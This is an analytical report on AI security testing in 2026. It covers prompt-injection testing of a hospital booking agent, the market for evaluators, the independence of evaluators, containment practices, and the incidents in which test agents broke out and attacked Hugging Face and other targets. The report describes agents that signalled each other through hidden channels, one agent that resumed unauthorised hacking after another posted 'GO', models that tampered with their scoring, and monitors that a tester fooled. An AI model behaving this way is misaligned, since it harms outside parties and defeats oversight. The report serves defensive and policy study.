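Suppose a vendor offers a hospital an agent that reads patients' emails and books appointments. The vendor's brochure says "ISO/IEC 42001 certified, and security-tested by a CREST-accredited firm". The hospital asks for the documents and works through the following questions.

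| Question | What the hospital finds |
|---|---|
| Who or what holds the certificate? | The vendor's management holds one and the testing firm holds the other. Neither covers the booking agent itself. |
| Who issued it, and who checked the issuer? | An accredited certifier issued the first. CREST assessed the testing firm directly. |
| Is it still valid? | Both are on the issuers' current registers. |
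| Exactly what is in scope? | The management certificate covers a document-search product made by another division. The testing firm has only the AI-Enabled Penetration Testing accreditation. |
| Which version did the tester examine, and when? | The version on sale in March. In September the vendor changed the model and gave the agent access to patients' calendars. |
| What did the tester do, and what happened? | It sent 200 emails containing hidden instructions, and the agent obeyed none of them. |
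| What triggers a new test? | Nothing in the contract does. The vendor expects to test again next March. |

The register is worth checking because a certificate may stay on a vendor's website after the accreditation behind it is no longer in force. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *CAB Status Update* lists suspensions, including a one-year suspension of an information-technology laboratory from July 2026.

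The brochure was accurate, but the hospital has learned little about the agent it would be buying. Even the clean test result is weak. By the rule of three, no failures in 200 independent attempts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.015)^100 ≈ 78%

The hospital could reasonably ask for a new test of the current version, with calendar access switched on, by a firm that holds the Security Testing of AI accreditation or can show equivalent experience. The contract should also require a retest after any change of model or tools, and require the vendor to report a suspended or withdrawn certificate within a few days. Until the new results arrive, the agent can work without calendar access and suggest appointments for a receptionist to confirm.

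## Choosing and paying a tester: how the market is built

The hospital now wants a new test of its booking agent and has to decide whom to hire. Testing is sold in two fairly separate markets. Organizations that use AI products, such as the hospital, buy tools and tests from security vendors, penetration-testing firms and bug-bounty platforms, which pay outside researchers for each valid flaw they report. A few frontier laboratories, which develop the most capable models, use specialist evaluators and government institutes, often before releasing a model.

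### Who pays, and for what

| Tester | Who pays | What the tester delivers | What access it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vendor, such as CrowdStrike | The company using the agent, usually by subscription | Automated attacks, a ranked list of weaknesses, and filters for live use | The agent, its tools and its logs |
| Penetration-testing firm | The company using or selling the agent, by project | A report on the flaws its staff found, and often a retest | A test copy and user accounts |
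| Bug-bounty platform | The company, for each valid flaw | Separate reports from many researchers | Usually what a customer can reach |
| Irregular | AI developers | Thousands of simulated attacks that measure a model's hacking skill | Unreleased models, often with classifiers off |
| Gray Swan | AI developers, for private tests | Attack success rates, and new attacks from its competitions | Models before and after release |
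| METR | Donors, plus a small contract with the European AI Office | Reports on whether agents could slip out of their developer's control | Internal models, their reasoning and confidential information |
| Government institutes, such as AISI | Taxpayers | Tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards | Whatever developers agree to provide |

Apollo Research, another specialist, tests whether models covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Hurel and colleagues report that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that its US counterpart tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

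The specialists get their money from different sources. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, an undated company announcement, mentions $80 million in funding and "millions in annual revenue", so investors had probably supplied most of its money by then. METR is a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies, although it uses significant free access to their models.

A laboratory may hire outsiders to confirm that its own tests were sound, to try different methods, or to do work for which it lacks staff. Hurel and colleagues take these three purposes from the Frontier Model Forum. The third is outsourcing, and even if the evaluator does it very well, nobody has checked the laboratory's judgement about what to test.

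Some testers work in both markets. Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, describes Alice, an Israeli firm that attacks models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere before release and also helps other companies test their live products. Alice raised $140 million in August 2026. According to press reports, its investors include SentinelOne, a security company that sells to many of the same customers.

Public bodies and specialist testers also have ties to each other. METR lists AISI among its funders, and Irregular names the UK government as a partner in vetting models' hacking skills. When two of these organisations agree about a model, their assessments may be less independent than they appear.

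### Security companies buy the start-ups

Established security companies have bought many of the start-ups that test or protect AI. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, an analyst's article from autumn 2025, counts eight vendors that spent more than $2.0 billion on them in 18 months. The prices it lists add up to about $2.6 billion, but five of the eight are approximate. According to Forrester, older security products could not deal with threats such as prompt injection, and vendors chose to buy the missing technology and experts instead of starting from scratch.

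| When | Buyer | Start-up | Reported price | Buyer's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million (estimate) | Add checks of AI models to its cloud security service |
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | Launch a product for securing AI |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Undisclosed | Build testing into its platform for company agents |
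| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | $95 million | Use the test results in its agent-security product |

CrowdStrike announced at the same time that it was buying Fiddler, which mainly monitors agents and explains their behaviour, and Dreadnode, which attacks models and agents with more than 100 known methods and ranks the weaknesses it finds. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fiddler cost $400 million. That is about four times the price of Dreadnode. Two deals prove little, but the difference may reflect customers' need for monitoring every day and testing only occasionally.

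According to *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026), CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian product will use Dreadnode's findings to recommend improvements. This is convenient for customers, but it also gives CrowdStrike a reason to emphasise weaknesses that its own products can fix.

Other kinds of company are buying too. Anaconda, which supplies software to data scientists, bought the AI security firm Enkrypt AI in August (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). Anthropic bought Opaque Systems in October (Kovacs, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, 2026). Opaque's technology protects sensitive data while an AI system uses it, so the deal did not give Anthropic a testing tool.

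### What the market figures count

Counts of security acquisitions vary by source. *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the trade publication SecurityWeek tracked 426 security mergers and acquisitions in 2025. Of these, 13 (about 3%) involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024. *Cyber-security-related M&A* (Shin, 2026) counts only 96 security acquisitions in 2025, so dividing the AI deals on one list by the total on the other would give a meaningless share.

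Growth may have been faster since then. Momentum Cyber's *2nd Most M&A Deals in a Quarter* (2026) reports more AI security acquisitions in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, and projects growth of over 400% for the year. The projection depends on an unusually busy quarter repeating, and the small 2025 total makes any percentage increase look large. Momentum Cyber also advises on such deals, so it benefits from interest in them.

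Some larger totals have little to do with testing AI, and a buyer should leave them out of a business case. Software Strategies Blog (2026) counts about $29 billion of acquisitions related to AI agents by Palo Alto Networks, but roughly $25 billion of that was for CyberArk, an identity-security company, and only around 2% was for Protect AI. The blog also dates F5's announcement of its CalypsoAI purchase to January 2026, although Forrester had listed the deal months earlier.

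A start-up's valuation can also differ from its sale price. Promptfoo was reportedly valued at $86 million after a funding round in July 2025, but OpenAI has not disclosed what it paid for the company. For Alice, Dina found estimates from $700 million in the Israeli press to nearly $1 billion from Alice's chief executive.

The hospital can't determine from these figures what a test should cost, but the cost of running the models gives a better idea of the minimum. At the rates given earlier, 300 runs could cost as little as $300 for container-escape attempts, or about $50,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra attacks on AISI's hardest network, excluding the testers' pay. A quotation should therefore separate staff time from model use and state the number and length of the runs.

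### Bundling, and a laboratory that owns a testing tool

A company that already pays a vendor to protect its computers can often add AI testing to the same contract. The vendor has already passed purchasing checks, and the security team can keep dealing with one supplier. An independent tester has to be good enough to justify a separate purchase. Sacra's *Bundling Threatens Independent AI Security* argues that bundling moves the buying decision from developers, who test while they build, to central security teams that prefer fewer suppliers.

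Bundling has advantages for a small security team, and a basic test that everyone runs may be more useful than an excellent one that few people buy. But Forrester warns that integrating an acquired product takes time, and advises customers to ask which features work now and whether the vendor will charge for them separately. A customer should also have somebody else test the vendor's filters periodically, since a vendor has little reason to publicise attacks that get past its product.

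Independent firms can still raise money. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*) and plans to spend it on protecting agents while they run. Its investors may well be hoping that a larger company will buy it.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a different worry, because customers use Promptfoo's tools to test systems built on rival models. Sacra considers this neutrality between models one of the product's main strengths. OpenAI (2026) says more than 25% of Fortune 500 companies trust the tools.

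Suppose a bank uses Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and a Claude model. OpenAI could bias the comparison in its own favor without falsifying any result. It could add new attacks on Claude sooner than new attacks on its own models, or train its models on the tool's attacks so that they score better on those attacks but not on others. If customers ran their tests on OpenAI's servers, the company might also learn how its rivals' models fail.

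These risks are hypothetical, and OpenAI has promised to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source version. Anyone can read that code, run it on their own computers and continue the project if OpenAI neglects it. But readers can't tell from the code which attacks the owner decided to leave out. The bank can test both models with the same version of Promptfoo, add its own attacks and, if the results are close, repeat the comparison with a tool whose owner sells no models.

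### One evaluator, several laboratories

Frontier laboratories have few specialist testers to choose from, and Irregular's misconfigured tests affected models from four laboratories. Laboratories that share an evaluator are exposed to the same errors. Suppose each evaluator has a 10% chance of making a serious setup error in a given year, and an error affects all its clients.

| | Four laboratories, four evaluators | Four laboratories, one evaluator |
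|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one laboratory is affected | 1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34% | 10% |
| Chance that all four are affected | 0.1^4 = 0.01% | 10% |

When laboratories share an evaluator, errors are rarer but each one affects more laboratories, and the average number affected stays the same. One fix also protects them all, provided the evaluator tells every client promptly.

Irregular told the affected developers in late July, according to Constantin, but the public learned of the four cases over seven weeks. Irregular says it timed its report to follow its customers' statements, out of respect for their processes. On 7 August, Martin reported that the firm had declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients. Google's case became public six weeks later. Irregular may have had a duty of confidentiality, and it says it made sure the victims were told. But a company that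 wanted to know which other models had attacked outsiders could not find out from Irregular.

Deadlines also put pressure on quality. Irregular usually gets at most 72 hours. If it runs 5,000 simulations in that time, one person spending ten minutes on each transcript would need 833 hours to read them all. A laboratory preparing a release has reason to want quick results, and an evaluator may worry that asking for more time will lose it the work. The 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend would make careful checks much easier.

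In response to the incidents, Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new containment process, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026).

### The terms of the METR–Redwood review

An evaluator can depend heavily on a laboratory that pays it nothing. OpenAI paid METR no fee for reviewing the Hugging Face attack, but it supplied the roughly $400,000 of model access that the investigators used. METR published the main terms of the arrangement with its findings, so outsiders can judge how independent the review was.

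OpenAI chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had earlier proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The review did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards or its planned repairs. It is good evidence about what the agents did and why, but it is not an approval of OpenAI's response.

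The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They could not query the research model that had carried out most of the attack, or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves. Much of the analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

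The investigators' best safeguard was to check whether OpenAI had given them enough data. They started with about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI. They took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack from the agents' board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found only three of the 15. OpenAI later found six with a more detailed search. After the investigators reported the gap, OpenAI provided a much larger set, and a new check indicated that the agents in it accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any evaluator that receives records from a client could similarly compare them with a second source.

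OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the research model. It commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

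According to the investigators, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text. Such a statement is useful because a tester who disagreed with a redaction could say so publicly. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

METR acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh review might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, which were unflattering to OpenAI. This pressure is more likely to have affected wording and borderline claims than the main findings, but readers can't tell which passages it affected.

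### What close cooperation gains and costs

METR had obtained somewhat better publication terms a few months earlier, when it assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies had no right to approve the public report and were sent a draft a week before publication only as notice.

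But the companies could redact or anonymise their own information, and any of them could have left silently before approving what METR would disclose. If companies with bad results leave and those with good results stay, the published reports will make the industry look safer than it is, even if each report is honest. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

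Testers who cooperate with a developer can get evidence that an outsider could not. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who worked inside Anthropic for several weeks to test the software that monitors its agents. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught this almost immediately. Anthropic is unlikely to have given this access to someone it didn't trust.

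Outsiders may not know that testing is under way. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover unreleased models, METR's relationships with laboratories, and its funding. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames.

METR's independence from laboratories' money also has a drawback. Its founder, Barnes, writes that METR must compete with those same laboratories for staff. METR does not present itself as a regulator, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR has not meant to claim that it audits anyone or provides meaningful oversight. Companies and journalists who call its reviews "audits" therefore claim more for them than METR does.

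### Four ways to make testers more independent

Testers can depend on laboratories for money, for access or for both, and the proposed remedies address different kinds of dependence.

Pooled funding would stop a tester's income from depending on a particular client. Laboratories would pay into a common fund, and a separate body would choose the testers and set the deadlines. A firm like Irregular could then ask for two more weeks without fear of losing the client. Pooled funding would help METR much less, because it already refuses laboratories' money but still needs their permission to see anything confidential.

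Taxpayers could pay instead, as they do for AISI, but governments have interests of their own. Hurel and colleagues note that in 2025 the US government refocused its testing centre on national security, including risks from adversaries' AI systems. Public funding doesn't guarantee competent containment either, as AISI's incident in July showed.

Mandatory access would address METR's problem, because a laboratory could not respond to a harsh report by denying the tester access next time. It would require a law, a way to decide which testers qualify, and strict protection for trade secrets. A reluctant laboratory might also hand over as little as the law allowed. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood the larger set of transcripts voluntarily, so the law would have to let testers request more data when a check revealed gaps.

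Disclosing the terms of an evaluation is the easiest remedy and needs no new institution. Every published evaluation could state who paid, who chose the questions and data, how long the tester had, and what the client could remove. Disclosure doesn't remove any pressure, but it lets readers take it into account. The METR–Redwood review is easier to trust because it explains its limits, and commercial evaluators could provide the same information on one page.

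Changing evaluators every few years would bring in new methods and keep laboratories and evaluators from becoming too comfortable with each other. This rotation works best in a market with many qualified firms. The AI testing market has few, so laboratories would be exchanging the same evaluators, and each new evaluator would be likely to make setup errors while building unfamiliar test environments. Keeping the regular evaluator and having a second one repeat a sample of its tests would provide much of the benefit at lower risk.

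Laboratories and evaluators could start disclosing their terms immediately. For the most capable models, combining mandatory access with pooled or public funding would do the most to make testers independent, because either measure alone would still leave them dependent on the laboratory for either money or access.

### Three testers for one job

The hospital has more testers to choose from than a frontier laboratory does. A specialist such as METR would be a poor fit, because the hospital wants to know whether a hostile email can make this agent reveal or change a patient's appointment. The hospital compares three offers.

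| | Security vendor's automated tool | Penetration-testing firm with AI experience | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the hospital pays | A subscription, perhaps within an existing contract | A fixed fee for an agreed number of days | A reward for each valid flaw, plus the platform's fee |
| What it does best | Repeats known attacks after every update | Finds new attacks that combine email, calendars and the clinic's routines | Brings in many people with different ideas |
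| What it may miss | Attacks missing from its library | Rare failures that take thousands of runs to appear | Anything the researchers find dull or poorly paid |
| What access it needs | A test copy of the agent, its tools and its logs | The same, plus the system prompt, the list of permissions and staff who can answer questions | A test copy with invented patients |
| Main conflict of interest | The vendor may want to sell the remedy | The firm may go easy on whoever might hire it again | Researchers earn more if a flaw seems serious |

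The penetration-testing firm is the best first choice because the booking agent has just gained access to calendars, and a person can work out how an attacker might exploit that. A good firm will also use automated tools, so the hospital gets some of their benefit. The hospital should hire the firm itself, because a firm working for the agent's vendor might leave awkward features out of the test or show the hospital only a summary.

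The automated tool comes next, if the firm delivers its successful attacks in a form the tool can rerun. A bug bounty makes more sense once the obvious flaws are gone, because otherwise the hospital will pay rewards for problems the tool would have found. A bounty also requires someone to read the reports, many of which may be duplicates or mistakes.

Whichever offer the hospital accepts, it should write a few of the laboratories' lessons into the contract. The contract should give the hospital the full report and the right to share it with other hospitals that use the same agent. It should require the tester to warn the hospital promptly about any fault in the test setup that could have affected the hospital, even if another client discovered the fault. It should also state who pays if the test harms an outsider.

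## Making containment routine, and what stands in the way

A good contract can make one test safer, but containment becomes routine only when an organisation takes the same precautions for every test and every working agent, including those nobody considers dangerous. The failures of 2026 point to six practices, each of which leaves a record that a customer or regulator could ask to see.

| Practice | Record to ask for | Sign that it is missing |
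|---|---|---|
| Documented boundaries | A current list of the files, networks and accounts each agent can reach | Staff learn about a connection from a transcript |
| Named owners | Who may stop each run, and who may restart it | An alert passes from team to team |
| Repeated checks | Dated results of network probes | The last probe is older than the last change |
| Rehearsed shutdown | The time the last drill took | Nobody knows how long a shutdown would take |
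| Vendor assurance | The vendor's own probe results, and a promise to report faults | The vendor offers only a certificate |
| Shared incident reports | Published accounts, including near-misses | Victims or newspapers break the news |

Nobody appears to have counted how many organisations follow all six practices, and the evidence on individual practices is patchy. Only 26 of the 68 coding-agent users in Prasakis's informal survey used a sandbox. Rashidi cites a test of seven prominent programs that connect agents to outside tools through MCP; most of the programs did not check the tools' descriptions for malicious instructions. The main evidence on ownership, drills and incident reports comes from the large laboratories' own accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened several of these practices only after July, so even the best-funded developers had not made them routine.

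Asking companies for the date and result of their last containment test would reveal more about how well they isolate their AI agents than a survey of public documentation. The documentation would not settle the question, because a company may isolate its agents well without describing how, or describe a sandbox whose network someone has left open.

### Useful agents need access

An agent with no access to anything is safe but useless, so someone has to decide what it can access. Existing tools often make this unnecessarily hard. Rashidi cites a review of 290 public misuse reports from 13 agent frameworks, which found that users routinely had to choose between giving an agent access to all their files and constantly approving its actions. Because the reviewers started from reports of misuse, their figures don't show how common the problem is.

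Agents can also keep permissions they no longer need. The bug-fixing agent may need the customer database for ten minutes to reproduce a fault and still have access a month later. A research system called PORTICO withdraws each permission as soon as the subtask ends. The review of misuse reports suggests having the file system hold an agent's changes in a staging area, where the user can inspect or undo them. Another system, Open Agent Passport, checks every tool call against a strict policy before it runs. In its designers' test, this cut the attack success rate from 74.6% to zero. But the designers of every isolation and access-control system in Rashidi's survey tested it against attacks they had built themselves, so other people's attacks might still succeed.

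Narrow permissions don't stop an agent from doing unrequested things with access it legitimately has. Researchers measured this in about 7,500 runs of harmless tasks. Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions was 0.0% when the prompt stated what the user had authorised and 17.1% when that statement was removed. Adding the statement takes only one sentence and is worthwhile for everyday work, although Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5 show that a model can stop keeping to a stated scope within a few turns.

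### Configurations drift

A boundary that was right in March may be wrong by September, because people keep adding tools and exceptions. Suppose a sandbox depends on 50 settings, and each has a 1% chance of going wrong in any month. The chance that nothing has gone wrong after six months is

0.99^(50 × 6) ≈ 5%.

In August Anthropic searched transcripts of its own recent evaluations for this kind of fault. In the runs that used its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking out of the sandbox. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise beyond the sandbox. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August risk report disclosed a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

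By spring, Anthropic was already creating training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes for roughly a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from broken tasks to opportunities to cheat. Each flagged environment had to pass a rebuilt review before returning to training.

Few organisations can freeze everything for a month. An easier practice is to rebuild the sandbox from a written configuration before every run, probe it with a script, and refuse to start if the probe fails. A temporary exception then disappears at the next run unless someone has added it to the configuration, where a reviewer can see it.

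### Evaluations fall between teams

Both companies already had measures in place that might have helped in July. OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning in many of its largest training runs and in most of its internal use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations that led to the attack. Anthropic had launched a company-wide security effort in April, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Teams could return to their old work only after meeting strict criteria, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

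Evaluations are easy to overlook because responsibility for them is split among several groups. Researchers choose the task, engineers run the servers, the security team looks for intruders, and a vendor may build the whole environment. OpenAI's May warnings about the message board got lost between teams this way.

It would help to keep any incident involving an agent open until one person has explained how the system failed and another has explained why the agent acted as it did. Under this rule, the July outage incident would have stayed open longer. The rule also needs a single owner for each evaluation, with enough authority to delay a release until the incident is explained.

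### Research is scattered

In a July 2026 survey, Rashidi sorted 39 papers on the security of coding agents into 17 categories and found that researchers in different categories rarely cite one another. Five papers propose ways to isolate agents and six propose ways to control their permissions, but none compares the two approaches on a shared test. A buyer who can afford only one approach can't tell from this research which would stop more attacks.

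Because of this separation, researchers can miss shared fixes for timing flaws. An agent may check a file, decide that it is safe, and then act after somebody has changed it. On a set of 66 tasks, combining three defences reduced the rate of such flaws only from 12% to 8%. Agents that connect to tools through MCP have a similar weakness because they may check a tool's description once and trust it from then on. Checking again immediately before use could help in both cases, but neither group of researchers cites the other.

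Every enforcement method in the survey relies on people writing the rules correctly, and this gap matters more for the summer's incidents. In Irregular's tests, people had made the mistake before any agent started work. Researchers could usefully measure how often engineers misconfigure a given sandbox and which designs make errors obvious.

Rashidi worked alone and devised the categories himself, and several contain only one paper, so his classification of the field is rough. He also describes a remedy that already works, the hacking contest. In 2026, Pwn2Own Berlin added a category for coding agents, with rules that excluded jailbreaks and unsafe settings. Contestants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, and one bug in Codex earned $40,000. A contest tests products from different companies under the same rules, with attackers who have no reason to hold back.

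### Models change faster than reviews

On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed the models Anthropic had 16 weeks earlier, on 15 July. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low. They also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

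Faster reviews would help, but careful ones take time, particularly when the evidence is confidential. The alternative is to make the developer wait. In late August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. Such a pause can put a company behind rivals that carry on, which is one reason Anthropic wants a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. Until that exists, an organisation can at least run containment tests in response to events, such as a jump in a model's hacking score, rather than on a fixed schedule.

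### Anthropic's August changes and METR's October review

Anthropic announced a set of changes on 31 August. Earlier sections described the blocking classifier and most of the rules for outside testers, and the table shows the progress made on the rest.

| Area | What Anthropic did | Position on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Paused them and asked every partner to commit to its rules | Running again |
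| Its own cyber tests | Paused them briefly and moved high-risk sandboxes to stronger isolation | Running again, while models try to break the new isolation |
| Training environments | Paused the riskier ones for several weeks | Most running; some awaiting manual review or a better classifier |
| Staff use of agents | Extended after-the-fact monitoring to most remaining uses | Still building controls against accidentally running agents with weaker protection |
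| Partners using Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards | Began writing similar rules | Unfinished |

Anthropic altered the classifier for training so that the model would have no incentive to evade it. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches a behaviour may learn to hide that behaviour instead of stopping it.

These changes cover boundaries, repeated checks and vendor assurance fairly well. The announcement has little on shutdown drills or on who may restart a halted test.

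Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from August, argues that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Several of the eight claims behind this argument concern the models themselves, such as that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The claims about limiting the damage are more guarded. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its protections would prevent a catastrophe if a model had a pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about.

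METR's reviewers tested this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted the low rating as their best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

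Some of the monitoring's limits are public. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a security blog, about half of the text that Anthropic's internal agents process reaches the main monitor at some point. A further stage removes false alarms and leaves around 50 runs a week for researchers to read. The system doesn't cover all use of agents, and there are simple ways to switch it off. Anthropic describes these only in the unredacted report. That is reasonable, because a future model could learn them from its training data if they were published, but it means outsiders have to rely on reviewers such as METR.

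For the October review, METR's reviewers read only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. METR had much more access for a separate November study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers could check less than they could with the October review.

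The reason for the low rating should worry anyone responsible for containment. If a model is safe mostly because it can't yet do enough damage, each improvement in its abilities weakens the case that it is safe, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

### Ordinary failures or a new kind of problem

People who agree on what happened in July still disagree about what kind of failure it was. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. On this view, the company failed to use known controls that would have prevented the attack.

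The cryptographer Matthew Green argues that the usual controls overlook how agents in separate sandboxes can still influence one another through shared channels. Conventional isolation is meant to stop code from escaping its sandbox, but two sandboxes could each pass an escape test while their agents exchanged messages through a cache, a log or a web page that both could use.

OpenAI's findings support him. In rare cases during training, agents with no tool for communicating with one another found indirect ways to do so. Typically, one agent left a note for its own later use and others found it. Some messages were hidden in web addresses listed on a shared index page. During the attack itself, one agent had stopped because it judged that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took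 this as permission and continued. The message influenced the first agent without any code entering its sandbox.

California better explains how the attack could have been stopped, since a read-only package mirror with no internet connection would have removed both the message board and the way out. Green's point matters more for the next design, because engineers can't make every shared service read-only, and agents may find channels that nobody has listed. Testers can look for these channels by giving one agent a random code word and asking a second agent, in another sandbox, to find it. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

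Anthropic blames its incidents on weak operational security and its models' behaviour, and suspects that flawed training contributed. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. None of the company's ordinary models went as far. However, another AI model simulated the outside world, and the training was far worse than normal. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding cheating can lead to such attacks, but not how much it contributed to the real ones.

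### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its testing is a public nuisance. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give details of all the incidents.

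None of this has been proved, and the number is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August report, however, OpenAI says its own alert on 19 July led to the discovery and that it then notified Hugging Face.

OpenAI replies that California's suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It points to its technical report, the independent review and its stronger safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

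Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

about what METR's investigators spent on AI models to study a single incident. Counting each misled customer as a violation could raise the total enormously. The other remedies may matter more in any case. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and a judge to order it to change them. A court order could make network probes and staffed monitoring compulsory for OpenAI years before any standard did.

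Some of the pressure to make containment routine comes from inside the laboratories. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released, and that both companies have found such models hard to contain or control in tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Doing so would protect customers, but the incidents of 2026 happened during testing, much of it on models that were not yet public. Anthropic says keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

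### What liability, insurance and reporting duties could change

Criminal law fits these incidents poorly. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins notes in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking offences depend on knowingly breaking in, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. Civil liability, however, can rest on carelessness. If a company had to pay for the damage its test agents caused, it would have good reason to spend a day probing the network. Clear liability would also settle whether developers or vendors pay, which currently depends on the contract.

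Liability works badly when the victim doesn't notice the attack or loses little, as in several of the summer's break-ins. It can also punish openness. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, and companies watching the case may decide to write less down.

An insurer could require dated probe results and a shutdown drill before covering a test, and this requirement would reach small testing firms that no regulator has time to inspect. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and few such records exist for runaway agents. A single fault can also produce many claims at once, as four laboratories that shared one evaluator discovered, so early policies would probably be expensive or exclude the worst cases.

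Reporting duties would supply the missing records. After the July attack, executives at other AI companies pressed OpenAI for details, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, 36 days after it disclosed its role. The report was detailed and useful, but other testers had been running similar agents in the meantime.

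Preparing to show records to an outsider can uncover problems. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its July search had missed, and through them a fourth incident.

A workable reporting duty would have two stages. Within a few days, the company would tell the victims and a government body what its agents had reached and which weakness they had used, so that others could check for the same fault. It would then give a full account within perhaps two months. The duty should also cover near-misses, because others can learn the same lesson from an open connection that no agent used as from one that led to a break-in. To encourage companies to report near-misses, the law could bar regulators from using a promptly filed report of one as evidence against the company that filed it, while leaving companies fully liable for any harm to outsiders.
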